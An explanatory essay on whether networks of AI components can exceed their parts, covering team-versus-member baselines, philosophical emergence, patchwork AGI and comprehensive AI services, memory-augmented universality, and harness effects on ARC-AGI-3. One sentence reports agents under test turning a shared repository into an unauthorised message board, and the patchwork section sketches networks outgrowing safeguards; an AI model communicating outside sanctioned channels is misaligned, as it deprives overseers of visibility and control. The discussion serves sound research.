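# Can a network of AI components exceed the capacity of its parts?

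## What would it mean for a network to exceed its parts?

AI developers routinely combine separately built parts, such as language models, search engines, databases and machines, into one system. A recurring hypothesis in AI research is that such a system could gain abilities that none of its parts has alone and that nobody foresaw. Researchers usually call this "emergence" or "synergy". Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, object that the use of both words rests mostly on informal judgement, so nobody can compare such claims or even properly dispute them. The difficulty is partly in deciding what counts as a part, but more in deciding what the whole must outperform.

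### The parts of an AI system

A component, or module, is any separately built part of a system. The central component in current systems is usually a model, which is a very large set of numbers, fixed during training, that turns an input such as text into an output. A language model on its own only produces text. It cannot look up today's exchange rate or run a program, and it can draw on last week's conversation only if something puts that conversation back into its input. Other components add these abilities. A tool is a program the model can call, such as a calculator or a search engine. An external memory stores information outside the model, for example in a database or a folder of notes. The scaffold, or harness, is the software around the model that manages its prompts, memory and tool calls.

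An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, in which it chooses an action, calls a tool and reads the result. *MAS-Orchestra* (2026) treats a system as single-agent as long as one model instance governs one control loop, even if that model uses tools and criticises its own drafts. A multi-agent system has two or more agents, at least one of which reads another's output.

Many multi-agent systems also have an orchestrator, an agent or program that splits a task and assigns the pieces. In a loan-underwriting example from *The Orchestration of Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the orchestrator assigns data extraction and credit scoring to separate worker agents. In the formal framework of *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), the orchestrator also decides how to combine the agents' outputs, whether to overrule an agent, whether memory persists between rounds, and when to stop.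 The same models can therefore work well or poorly together depending on how they are orchestrated.

Hardware also belongs on the list. A camera or a thermometer supplies readings that no model could work out from its training data, and a robot carries out movements. A processor allows more agents to run at once, or each to reason for longer, but it adds no new kind of input or action.

### Four claims in one phrase

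"More than the sum of its parts" can mean four things, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

The most modest claim is that the system beats the best-member baseline, which is the score of its strongest single component on the same tasks. Organisational psychologists speak of strong synergy when a team matches or exceeds its best member, and of weak synergy when it exceeds only the average member. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) applied the stricter standard to teams of four language models that discussed each problem for four rounds and then voted. On 100 problems from MATH-500, a mathematics test, the team scored 63% and its best member 73.5%. On 100 problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, the team scored 28% and its best member 29%. A team can thus have weak synergy even when running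 its strongest model alone would work as well or better.

A stronger claim is that the system solves tasks that no member can solve. Testing it requires comparing the system with the union baseline, the share of tasks that at least one component can solve alone. Beating the best member is not enough, because if one model is good at algebra and another at law, a program that sends each question to the right model will outscore both without solving any question that neither could solve alone. In *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together*, Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) trace this baseline to the "truth-wins" standard of Lorge and Solomon (1955), which credits a human team with a correct answer whenever any member finds it independently.

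The union is a demanding standard because reaching it by selection alone requires picking the right member every time. *The Law of Multi-Model Collaboration* (2025) stresses that such a perfect selector is a theoretical limit, not a system anyone could run. Confusing the union with the best-member baseline can make a result look far worse than it is. On Humanity's Last Exam, the team in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* scored 41.1% below the union's 47.5%, but only one percentage point below its best member. When the team was told which member had the most expertise on each problem, it reached 36%, above the best member but still well below the union.

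The union leaves more room for improvement when the members fail on different questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, at least one of the four models tested by Pappu, El and colleagues was right on 88.8% of questions, while the best single model was right on 78%. On the same test, *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (2026) found a gap of only 3.03 points, because in most of its pools of five all the answers were identical, which left nothing to gain from choosing among them.

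Some teams exceed the union. Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues describe a competition problem that all three members of a team first answered wrongly. One model found the central idea but miscounted, a second corrected the count, and a third checked the repaired argument. Across five mathematics and physics tests, their teams averaged 66.7%, against a union of 59.0%. The teams ran up to ten learned strategies on each problem, so extra attempts could in principle explain part of the gain. The researchers ran a separate control for this possibility.

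Alballa, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *COMED*, examined this question case by case on MedQA, a test of medical knowledge. They sampled four lines of reasoning from each of two models, then let the models exchange summaries. When none of the initial samples contained the right answer, the exchange still produced it in 14.2% of cases, though some of these correct answers may have been lucky because the test is multiple-choice. The exchange also turned some right answers wrong, and for the stronger model this happened slightly more often than the reverse. A system can therefore solve tasks that none of its parts solved alone and still end up with a lower total.

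A team of five agents may use five times as much computation as a single agent, which could use that extra computation to make more attempts or check its work. The equal-resource baseline is the best score one component reaches when given the same resources as the whole system, whether measured in text generated, money, time or tool calls. This baseline guards against crediting the arrangement of the parts for gains that came from extra resources. Researchers disagree about how real teams perform against it.

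The last claim, that nobody foresaw the ability, compares a result with a forecast, not with another system. A team could beat all three baselines as its designers predicted, or surprise them while still performing worse than its best member.

### An invented example

In a made-up example, models A and B attempt the same 100 tasks. A solves 60 and B solves 50, with 35 solved by both, so the union of their solved tasks is 60 + 50 − 35 = 75. Working as a team, they solve 82. A alone solves 80 when given the team's whole budget.

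| Claim | Comparison | Team's margin |
|---|---|---|
| It beats its best member | A alone: 60 | 22 |
| It solves tasks outside the union | A or B alone: 75 | at least 7 |
| It beats one member with equal resources | A with the team's budget: 80 | 2 |
| Nobody foresaw its ability | A forecast made beforehand | unknown without one |

The second row includes "at least" because the team's total doesn't show which tasks it solved. If the team solved all 75 tasks in the union, it solved 7 others. If it failed 5 of the 75, it solved 12 others to reach 82. The number of others could be anything from 7 to 25, and only a task-by-task record would show the exact number. Even a team with a total of 70 might have solved a task that neither member could.

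With the larger budget of 80, A alone solved at least 5 tasks outside the union, which also changes how to interpret those 7 tasks. "Tasks that no member can solve" meant only tasks that no member solved with the budget it had at the time. Any report of a team passing the union therefore needs to state how many attempts each member got.

That leaves a margin of only 2. If the 100 tasks are a sample from a larger set of similar tasks, a score near 80 has a sampling error of about four points, and a fresh sample could easily put A ahead. But even with equal totals, the team and A could solve different tasks. The team solved at least 2 tasks, and perhaps as many as 20, that A failed with the full budget. Someone who needs those tasks done has a reason to use the team, whatever the totals are.

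The arithmetic works because A and B can attempt the same tasks, but it does not work when the parts differ in kind. A camera, a robot arm and a language model cannot sort any parcels alone, so their union is zero, and an assembled system that sorts even one parcel exceeds every baseline. More computation would not enable the language model to lift a box. Riedl and Rosas note that the usual comparisons leave out tasks with no single-agent baseline. They suggest studying such tasks by randomising which parts go together and rating each part's skill on other tasks.

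### Weak and strong emergence

Philosophers use "emergence" in two very different senses, strong and weak. Chalmers, in *Varieties of Emergence* (2002) and *Strong and weak emergence* (2006), calls a high-level phenomenon strongly emergent when truths about it cannot be deduced, even in principle, from truths about the lower level. If an AI network had a strongly emergent ability, complete knowledge of its models, code and messages would not explain that ability, and science would need new fundamental laws to do so. Chalmers accepts one clear case, consciousness. Bedau, in *Weak Emergence* (1997), finds the notion "uncomfortably like magic" and notes that its defenders kept citing the same few papers, which were by then about twenty-five years old.

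Bedau calls a large-scale state of a system weakly emergent if it follows from the rules that govern the parts, together with the external conditions, but we can derive it only by simulation. His main illustration is the Game of Life, a grid of cells with one rule. A dead cell comes alive when exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives only with two or three living neighbours. This rule produces the "glider", a pattern of five cells that travels diagonally across the grid. Another five-cell pattern, the R pentomino, grows irregularly, and Bedau knew of no way to find out whether the growth ever stops except to let the game run.

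Claims about what AI networks can do involve only weak emergence. A network's outputs follow from its models, its code, the messages between components, random draws and outside inputs. Bedau counts inputs and chance events among the external conditions, so the outputs can still be derived when a network uses a camera or random sampling. With a complete record, an engineer could in principle replay the whole run. Whether a network could be conscious is a separate question that task scores would not settle.

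Bedau and Chalmers define weak emergence somewhat differently. Bedau's criterion is formal, in that even a calculator of unlimited speed could derive the phenomenon only by simulation. For Chalmers, a phenomenon is weakly emergent when it is unexpected given the principles of the lower level. A workable definition for AI networks is a looser version of Bedau's, in which the property follows from the parts and their interactions, but people in practice find it only by running or simulating the system. Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, argues that the need for simulation is not enough, and that the large-scale states must also be compressible, meaning that a description shorter than a full listing captures them. A glider meets this condition, but patternless noise does not, though it may be just as hard to derive.

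Whether a result is "unexpected" depends on the observer. In a newsgroup post, *Thoughts on emergence*, Chalmers (1990) called emergence a psychological property that depends on what an observer finds interesting and how hard that observer finds the deduction. In the invented example, a user who has seen only the separate results of A and B, and who assumes that a team can at best pick the right member, expects no more than 75 and is surprised by 82. The designer, who ran a pilot and recorded a forecast of about 80, is not surprised, although the team is the same. Calling an ability unforeseen is therefore a claim about particular people at a particular time, and checking it requires a record of what they predicted and what they knew.

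### The logic-gate objection

A sceptic can reply that all this is trivial, since a computer unsurprisingly does things that no logic gate can do. Chalmers likewise argued in 1990 that if emergence means only that a whole has properties its parts lack, then file cabinets, decks of cards and XOR gates have it too. An XOR gate outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, and engineers build it from simpler gates, none of which does this alone.

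More exact measures have the same problem. Riedl and Rosas divide the information that two sources carry about an outcome into what the sources share, what is unique to each, and synergy, which is available only from both together. By their criterion, a system is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about the outcomes that matter for its task. An XOR gate with two random inputs gets the highest possible value on this measure. Either input alone gives no information about the output, but the two together determine it, so the full bit of information is synergy. The criterion detects interaction between parts, which may be useless or routine.

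The same holds for teams of agents. Riedl and Rosas describe an experiment in which ten agents each proposed a number, and the sum had to match a hidden target, with only "too high" or "too low" as feedback. The groups showed measurable synergy, but a single agent controlling the whole sum could find the target by repeatedly halving the range. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) states that its claim concerns synergy between agents, not whether they outperform a solo agent.

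The sceptic is right that composition alone is unremarkable, since most engineering consists of building things that do what their parts cannot. Three further conditions make the question about AI networks interesting.

One criterion is generality. A gain on a single type of puzzle is a useful product feature, but a gain across many unrelated tasks would bear on bolder ideas such as patchwork AGI, in which a network has general intelligence even though none of its agents does. Generality alone is not sufficient, since an ordinary computer can in principle carry out any computation that another machine can.

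The computer's abilities are designed, since engineers specified what it should do and arranged the gates accordingly. Chalmers contrasts a program in COBOL, a business programming language, where "you only get out what you put in", with an operating system that happens to overload at about 35 users, a figure that appears nowhere in its design. The Game of Life contains both designed and undesigned behaviour. Gliders follow from the rule without anyone having put them there, but the working computer that Conway, the game's inventor, showed to be possible inside it depends on a careful arrangement of gliders and the patterns that emit them. AI teams often fall in between. The models studied by Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues devised their own ways of working together, but inside a search procedure that the researchers had built for that purpose. The same paper recounts a less designed case from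 July 2026, in which agents under test at OpenAI turned a shared software repository into an unauthorised message board.

The remaining condition is that people who knew the components, the scaffold and the connections between them did not predict the ability. Their surprise is much stronger evidence than a casual user's, which proves little. It also matters in practice. Before releasing a system, designers can test for an ability they predicted, but they have no reason to write a test for one that never occurred to them.

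## Why might general intelligence arise from joining existing systems?

The boldest prediction about unforeseen abilities is that a network of limited AI systems could come to do almost everything people can. Researchers call an AI system with that range artificial general intelligence (AGI), and most have imagined it as a single system. Others have argued for about forty years that it could arise from many limited parts, though they disagree on whether someone has to design the whole.

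### From one mind to an industry of services

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, presented the best-known early version of this idea in *The Society of Mind* (1986). He described the human mind as a vast number of simple processes, each mindless by itself, that interact to produce everything we call thinking. He called these processes agents, but they are far simpler than today's AI agents, each of which contains a complete language model. Minsky began developing the theory with Seymour Papert in the early 1970s, and much of it came from his attempts to make a machine with a robot arm and a video camera build things from children's blocks. He attributed intelligence to the diversity of the mind's processes, which can store knowledge in different forms and serve different purposes, rather than to any single principle. But Minsky was explaining how one mind works, and he did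 not predict in the book that connecting separately built machines would create a mind.

AI researcher Ben Goertzel based a plan for building a mind on a similar idea, which he calls "cognitive synergy". His architecture has several kinds of memory, such as those for facts, skills and past events, and a learning process suited to each. When one process gets stuck, it can draw on the others. For example, a program that reasons about facts may face too many possible inferences to try them all, and a record of similar past episodes could narrow the search. This works only if engineers design the processes to help one another.

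Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) applied the idea to the whole AI industry instead of a single mind. He observed that companies already offered AI as services, such as translation and image recognition, and that many services ran inside other services. A self-driving car that talks with its passengers, for example, needs separate components for vision, planning and speech. He expected developers to keep combining narrow services into broader ones.

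The crucial step in Drexler's model is automating AI research, which consists of many tasks, such as designing chips or devising training methods. None of these tasks requires competence at everything, so if AI can automate human tasks one by one, it can automate these too. The result would be a service that develops new services. Drexler argues that the services together would then have general intelligence, because they could supply whatever new ability people asked for, even though no single agent would have all the abilities. He called this "comprehensive AI services" (CAIS), and wrote in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, slides for a January 2019 workshop, that the "C" in CAIS does the work of the "G" in AGI.

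Drexler pictures all possible tasks as a space in which similar tasks lie close together, and each service as a tile that covers one region. When a task falls into a gap between tiles, a slower and more expensive system trains a new service for it. If that fails, an automated research system can search for new architectures, training methods and data. Although all these steps are deliberate, Drexler warns that connected services might develop unintended and risky agent-like behaviour, and he calls for more research on how to avoid it.

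Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer and mathematician, had earlier described a possibility that involved no designer. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) listed four ways greater-than-human intelligence might arise, one of which was that large computer networks and their users might "wake up". This claim is more modest than it sounds, because the users already bring human intelligence to the network. Vinge discussed networks under the heading of "intelligence amplification", alongside software for group work and teams of humans and computers at chess tournaments. He also wrote that in a world full of networked devices it might seem "as if our artifacts as a whole had suddenly awakened", but there he appears to be describing how fast a breakthrough would spread, not claiming that the connections would cause it. He offered analogies with biology but did not explain how more connections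 would lead to more intelligence.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, criticised claims of this kind in his essay *The Futility of Emergence* (2007). He argued that when people hear that intelligence "emerges" from neurons, they feel they have an explanation but cannot predict anything they could not predict before. His test is to delete the word, or replace it with "magic", and see whether the sentence loses any content. He did not object to saying that one thing arises from another if the speaker then gives a specific mechanism. Vinge's remark fails this test. Bedau's weak emergence does better because it makes a definite claim about how people can derive a system's behaviour, but it does not help predict which networks will be capable, so a serious version of the hypothesis still needs a mechanism.

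### The patchwork argument

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork", a network of agents with complementary skills and tools in which no single agent is generally intelligent. They name Drexler's model as a precedent.

They illustrate the mechanism with a financial report. Agent A, the orchestrator, asks Agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C, a specialist in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D, which can run code, uses the figures and the news to analyse trends. Agent A then combines the results into a summary. In their view, the system can do financial analysis although none of the four agents can do it alone.

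The general argument has five premises:

1. AI systems differ in what they do well and in which tools they can use.
2. Shared protocols let these systems find and call one another.
3. An orchestrator, or the agents themselves, can split a task and send each piece to a system with the right skill.
4. The gains from this division of labour are larger than the losses from coordination.
5. A network that covers enough kinds of task has general intelligence.

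If all five premises are true, AGI could arise from a network without anybody having built a generally intelligent model. The premises apply whether or not anyone plans the network. Tomašev and colleagues accept that developers might assemble one on purpose, and note that those developers could then build in safeguards. They worry more about a network that grows out of many separate commercial decisions, because people might not recognise for some time that it had become an AGI.

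The network may also include humans. Tomašev and colleagues concede that this arguably makes the idea trivial, since a system with people in it can do what people do. They would still count a network as patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if it set its own objectives and hired humans only for narrow expert work or physical jobs. This nearly reverses Vinge's picture, in which networks amplify their users' intelligence.

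### Are the skills complementary?

There is plenty of evidence that AI skills are uneven. Tomašev and colleagues point out that the same model can reason at PhD level on a hard problem and make an embarrassing mistake on an easy one. Scaffolds add to the unevenness because software that guides an agent through the usual steps of one field can make it worse in others. The strongest models are also too expensive for most jobs, so businesses choose cheaper ones that are good enough, which creates a market for specialists.

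A network benefits from uneven abilities only if one system's strengths cover another's gaps. In the results described earlier, the models in Pappu, El and colleagues' study partly covered for one another on science questions, but the members of most pools in *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* gave identical answers. Differences in tools and data access more reliably let systems cover each other's gaps. An agent that can open a company's private database can use information that an agent without access can't get, however skilled it is.

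Cost gives a reason to expect that large networks of specialists will exist, but much less reason to expect that they will outperform their best member. If a cheap specialist does a job almost as well as the strongest model, a business has a good reason to use the specialist, but doing so gives the network no ability that the strongest model lacked.

Drexler argued for specialisation on other grounds. Organic chemistry and financial management have little to do with each other, so separate systems can learn them in parallel, as separate people do. He thought it would be surprising if one network architecture were best for choosing moves in the board game Go, recognising faces and translating English into French. He also found it hard to imagine what it would mean for a single system to generalise across all human knowledge. General-purpose language models have since made this much easier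 to imagine.

One of Drexler's own examples also counts against his view. He cites a 2017 translation system as evidence that intelligent systems naturally divide labour. In that system, a managing component sent fragments of sentences to a few small "expert" networks chosen from thousands, and the experts specialised during training without anyone assigning them specialties. But the experts were parts of one model, which its developers trained as a whole. Specialisation may well be useful everywhere, but that is no reason for the specialists to be separate products from separate companies.

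### Can the network find the right part?

The best-supported premise is that standard protocols for connecting AI systems are emerging. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in 2024, is a standard way of connecting models to tools and data. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, released in 2025, is a standard way of connecting agents to each other. If 100 systems all need to work with one another, a shared standard replaces 4,950 separate connections, one for each pair, with one implementation per system. Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of such standards may push networks towards general ability as strongly as progress in the agents' own skills does.

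How soon this happens also depends on economics. Tomašev and colleagues compare AI agents with electricity and information technology, where businesses first spent heavily on reorganisation and their measured productivity fell before it rose. If agents remain expensive to install and connect, the network will stay sparse. If the cost drops close to zero, they expect the network might become complex faster than anyone can build safeguards for it.

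A protocol lets one agent call another, but the caller still has to know which agent is good at the job. Drexler suggested representing every task and every service as a vector, a long list of numbers, and training these vectors so that a task lies close to the services that suit it. Searching them would be fast, as he cites a method that finds 100 near neighbours among more than ten million vectors in milliseconds. The hard part is making distance a good predictor of performance, which he presented as a direction for research. Past results can supply the training data for familiar tasks, but a generally intelligent system has to handle tasks that nobody has tried before, for which no such results exist.

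None of the agents in the financial report example can produce the report alone, largely because each has only some of the tools. A single capable model with a search engine, a document parser and the ability to run code could plausibly carry out the same steps. The example shows that combining tools and skills lets a system do more, but it is weaker evidence that several agents can do what one well-equipped agent cannot.

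Agent A, the orchestrator, also has to work out what a financial report should contain, split the job, choose a suitable agent for each piece, and detect if Agent C has reported quarterly revenue as annual revenue. An orchestrator that could do this for every kind of human task would need much of the general intelligence that the network was supposed to supply. The hypothesis would then still have to explain how to build that intelligence into a single component.

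Drexler's partial answer is that coordination is a skill of its own, narrower than all the skills it coordinates. Human organisations do things that no individual could, yet the manager of a chemical plant needs only a small part of what the chemists know. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a patchwork of agents might not even need a central orchestrator. Agents could find each other in public directories and ask for help or buy services, much as traders respond to prices without anyone overseeing the whole market. But managers and traders are people, who already have general intelligence. Companies and markets show that such participants can achieve more together than alone, which doesn't establish that general intelligence can arise from trade among participants that lack it.

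Coordination also takes effort, though Tomašev and colleagues list several reasons why it may take less for AI agents than for people. Agents can exchange a lot of information quickly, a coordinating agent can deal with every member directly, without layers of management, and many members may be copies of one model, which makes conflicting aims less likely. But copies also share the model's gaps, so the more a network relies on them, the less its members can complement one another, unless their tools or scaffolds differ. Experiments that give teams and single agents the same resources have had mixed results, so the premise that gains exceed losses may not hold for every kind of task.

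### Why the change could be sudden

Tomašev and colleagues describe two ways a network could become a patchwork AGI. Skills might build up slowly, or somebody might introduce a better orchestrator, which splits tasks more sensibly and picks the right tools and scaffolds more often. The second route could be fast because the skills would already be there. Unlike a new specialist, which improves one kind of task, a new orchestrator could improve every task the network handles.

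An example with made-up numbers shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a job has ten steps, each step must go to a suitable agent, and one wrong choice ruins the job. If the orchestrator chooses correctly 80% of the time at each step, independently of the other steps, the network finishes 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of its jobs. If a new orchestrator chooses correctly 95% of the time, the network finishes 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The network then finishes more than five times as many jobs with the same agents.

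Real networks would show a smaller jump wherever they can detect a mistake and try again. Better routing also doesn't help with tasks that require a skill the network lacks. The jump is abrupt only if the orchestrator improves abruptly. If developers improve it by a percentage point at a time, the number of finished jobs rises steeply but without a break. Tomašev and colleagues consider it possible that the whole process would be continuous, with no clear moment when general intelligence arrives.

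### Would broad coverage count as general intelligence?

Even a network that could do most human tasks might not qualify as intelligent. In *Large language models and emergence* (2025), Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell distinguish emergent capabilities from emergent intelligence. An emergent capability is a new skill at a particular kind of task, which may appear suddenly when a system grows or reorganises internally. In their example, accuracy at adding three-digit numbers rose from 1% in a language model with 6 billion parameters to 80% in a version with 175 billion. Kilov summarises the distinction and then attacks it in *Emergence is Overrated* (2026).

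Emergent intelligence is the ability to solve many different problems with a few compact ideas, adapted by analogy with little change. The inverse square law, for example, describes gravity, electrostatic force and the loudness of sound at a distance. Krakauer and colleagues call this doing "more with less". A system that adds a new module for every new task does "more with more", and they deny that "vast assemblages of diverse calculators" are intelligent in this sense. A patchwork AGI that worked only by sending each task to a specialist would be such an assemblage.

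Kilov replies that the standard would also rule out most human thinking. In a 1980 experiment by Gick and Holyoak, participants had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Participants had already read about a general who split up his army and attacked a fortress along several roads at once. When the experimenters did not say the story was relevant, only 3 of 15 participants found the solution. In another of their experiments, they told participants to use the story, and all of them found the solution.

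Expert knowledge is often just as narrow. In studies that Kilov collects, radiologists were no better than other people at finding Waldo in a crowded picture, chess experts lost most of their superior memory for positions when the pieces were placed at random, and expert accountants had more trouble than novices applying a tax law that replaced an old one. He concludes that experts rely mainly on large stores of specific patterns, and that their apparent flexibility comes from having seen so many cases. He argues that if we call this intelligence in people, we should also call an "archipelago of experts" intelligent, even though it is a system of millions of specialised modules with no unifying principles.

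Kilov suggests that scientists who repeatedly find unifying principles may be the lucky few among the thousands who tried. He compares them to people who get at least fifteen heads in twenty tosses of a fair coin, which he estimates about ten in every 10,000 people would do. The correct number is about 200, which would strengthen the comparison. But this is only an analogy, and Kilov accepts that discoveries such as the inverse square law are real examples of transfer between fields.

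His studies are good evidence that human experts are more brittle than they look, but weaker evidence for the archipelago, because they mostly test what people can do with knowledge they already have. A radiologist with no special talent for finding Waldo can still learn to drive, follow a new recipe or change careers. A fixed collection of modules can't learn a task that none of its modules covers. Drexler's model can gain new abilities because it includes a service that develops new services. That makes it a better candidate for general intelligence than an archipelago of any size.

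Krakauer and colleagues could still point to how much time and training learning takes. Kilov reports that they cite experiments in which humans picked up a task from spoken instructions within minutes, while other primates needed long training by trial and error. A network that had to collect data and train a new module for every unfamiliar request would be closer to the other primates. How much this matters depends on why someone is asking. Someone who wants to know which jobs a network could take over, or what damage it could do, mainly needs to know the range of tasks it can do. How easily it learns matters most for problems that are new to everyone.

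The tumour experiment also suggests that a network could contain the right specialist for a task and still fail to route the task to it. The participants had the right idea in memory, but most didn't connect it with the problem until someone told them to.

### Could a single model become general first?

Kilov remarks that large language models already work like vast collections of specialised patterns. If he is right, an archipelago could exist inside one model, and nobody would need to join separate systems. This is a problem for any claim about the order in which these systems will appear. Drexler expected comprehensive services to come before highly capable general agents, and patchwork AGI in the strict sense requires a period in which a network is generally intelligent but none of the models in it is.

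Tomašev and colleagues defend the claim by citing the limits of individual models. They write that no model comes close to covering the full range of human abilities, and that most models have a time horizon of less than three hours on software tasks. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half of the time.

The paper's three-hour figure is out of date for the strongest models, though it remains in a revised version that cites work from 2026. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes. A later correction lowered recent values by up to 20%, which still leaves more than four hours. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR gave an early version of Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of 16 hours or more. METR considers measurements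 above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the true figure could be much higher.

Longer time horizons weaken the case for patchwork AGI, because if one model can keep working on a long task, there is one less reason to divide the task among several agents. But the tasks are mostly about software, so the results are little evidence of breadth. A model that can complete two days of programming may still be unable to inspect a bridge or open a hospital's records. METR also tests each model inside a scaffold with tools, so its results already describe a small system of components.

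Better models would also improve a network, both as specialists and as orchestrators. But a model good enough to orchestrate every kind of task may also be good enough to do most of the pieces itself. The faster individual models improve, the shorter the period in which a network could be generally intelligent before any of its members is, and there may be no such period. Networks would still be a concern in that case. Tomašev and colleagues note that people may need to govern the interactions between AI systems even when each system is an AGI.

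## How does joining different components create a new ability?

The patchwork argument relies on agents that divide work by skill, but a combination can gain abilities in other ways. A memory can carry information from one model call to the next, and a checker can reject a model's wrong answers. Most working systems also use a lot of extra computation and careful human design, so a high score does not by itself show that the combination produced the ability.

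### Memory and a loop

Checking brackets is a simple example. In a correct string, such as "(()())", every opening bracket has a matching closing bracket, and the nesting can go to any depth. A device with a fixed number of internal states cannot check all such strings. Suppose it has 1,000 states and has read between 0 and 1,000 opening brackets. There are 1,001 possible counts, so at least two, say 400 and 700, must leave the device in the same state. If 400 closing brackets follow, the device must give the same answer in both cases, although only the first string is correct.

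A counter solves the problem. The device adds one for each opening bracket and subtracts one for each closing bracket. It accepts the string if the count never falls below zero and ends at zero. It now needs to look at only one bracket at a time, and the counter can stay small, since 20 binary digits are enough for brackets nested a million deep.

Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, proved the much more general result that Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google model from 2022, can simulate a universal Turing machine once it has an external memory. A universal Turing machine can simulate every other Turing machine, and computer scientists generally accept that Turing machines can carry out any computation that any machine can. By itself, a language model that reads inputs of limited length and always gives the same output for the same input is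 equivalent to a device with a fixed number of states. A Turing machine adds an unlimited tape to such a device, which reads and writes the tape one symbol at a time.

The memory stores values under names, and one of these values is the next prompt. In each cycle, a short program fetches that prompt, inserts into it the symbol at the current tape position, and sends the result to the model. The model's reply gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the name of the next prompt. The program stores all this and starts the next cycle, until it reaches an instruction to halt.

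The Turing machine that Schuurmans chose has 15 states and two symbols, which gives 30 combinations. One state does the same thing whichever symbol it reads, so only 29 different prompts can occur. Schuurmans ran all 29, and the model answered each one correctly. Every step of every computation uses one of these prompts, so the simulation stays correct however long it runs.

The proof assumes unlimited memory, which no real machine has. It also assumes that the model runs at temperature zero, where it always picks the most probable next piece of text, so a prompt checked once gives the same output every time. The program around the model may do only simple processing that needs a fixed number of states, because otherwise the new power could come from the program. Schuurmans also calls the model's behaviour "brittle". Some other models failed, and he could not get reliable answers to instructions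 of the form "if this, do that, otherwise do something else".

None of the parts is universal alone, so the combination has an ability that no part has. Running the model for longer would not make it universal, because it would still have a fixed number of states. But the result was not surprising, since Turing had described machines with a finite controller and an unlimited tape in the 1930s. It also came mostly from human design. Schuurmans wrote the prompts that make up the program, and a table with 29 entries could replace the model. A universal system can run any program that somebody gives it, but that does not mean it can work out which program a problem needs.

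A follow-up, *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024), describes the earlier result's reliance on an outside program as a weakness and concludes that language models do not need added memory to be universal. A model that keeps writing text and reading it back already has a kind of memory, so whether memory is a separate component depends on whether that text counts as part of the model.

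### What a better memory adds in practice

A recent test shows how much the handling of memory can matter. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games that come without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra inside two different harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses the conversation when it gets long. These are some of the scores and total costs from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

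| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |

Extra computation cannot explain the difference, because the better results took less of it. When both harnesses solved the same game at the same effort setting, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra with reasoning switched off in one harness beat Astra at maximum reasoning in the other by 34 points.

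OpenAI had explained the likely reason a few weeks earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which examined why an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so badly. The official harness deleted the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI's researchers kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest in showing its own product at its best, but ARC Prize's results for Astra point the same way.

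The comparison shows that one arrangement beats another with fewer resources. It does not show what the model can do without a loop and a memory, because both harnesses include them. The choice of baseline score is also debatable. OpenAI trains its models to use their earlier reasoning, so one could say that the Standard harness removes this ability rather than that the other harness adds it. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as the same minimal test for every company's models, and thinks a future AGI should be able to pass it.

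ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more moves than people, even in games the systems could finish. Instead, Astra at maximum effort with the Provider Adapter used fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels. Memory alone doesn't explain this, since GPT-5.6 Sol had similar memory settings in OpenAI's test and scored only 38.3%, though on a different set of games. The result seems to have depended on both the better model and the better memory.

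ARC Prize also tried Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run its own programs. In a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict where patrols would go, then a fourth to compare those predictions with what happened. Here people supplied a place to run code, and the model built the other components itself.

### A generator and a checker

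Recognising a right answer is often easier than finding one. A completed Sudoku takes a minute to check, and a computer can test a program automatically. A system can therefore have a model generate many answers and a checker accept only the good ones.

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each try, the tries are independent, and the checker is perfect. The chance that 300 tries all fail is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the system succeeds about 95% of the time, even though the model itself has not improved. Without the checker, there would be 300 answers, about three of them right, and no way to tell which. Taking the most common answer would help only if the model gave the right answer more often than any single wrong one.

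The 1% success rate has to apply to each problem separately. A model that always solves one problem in 100 and never solves the other 99 also averages 1%, but it will not solve any more problems with 300 tries at each.

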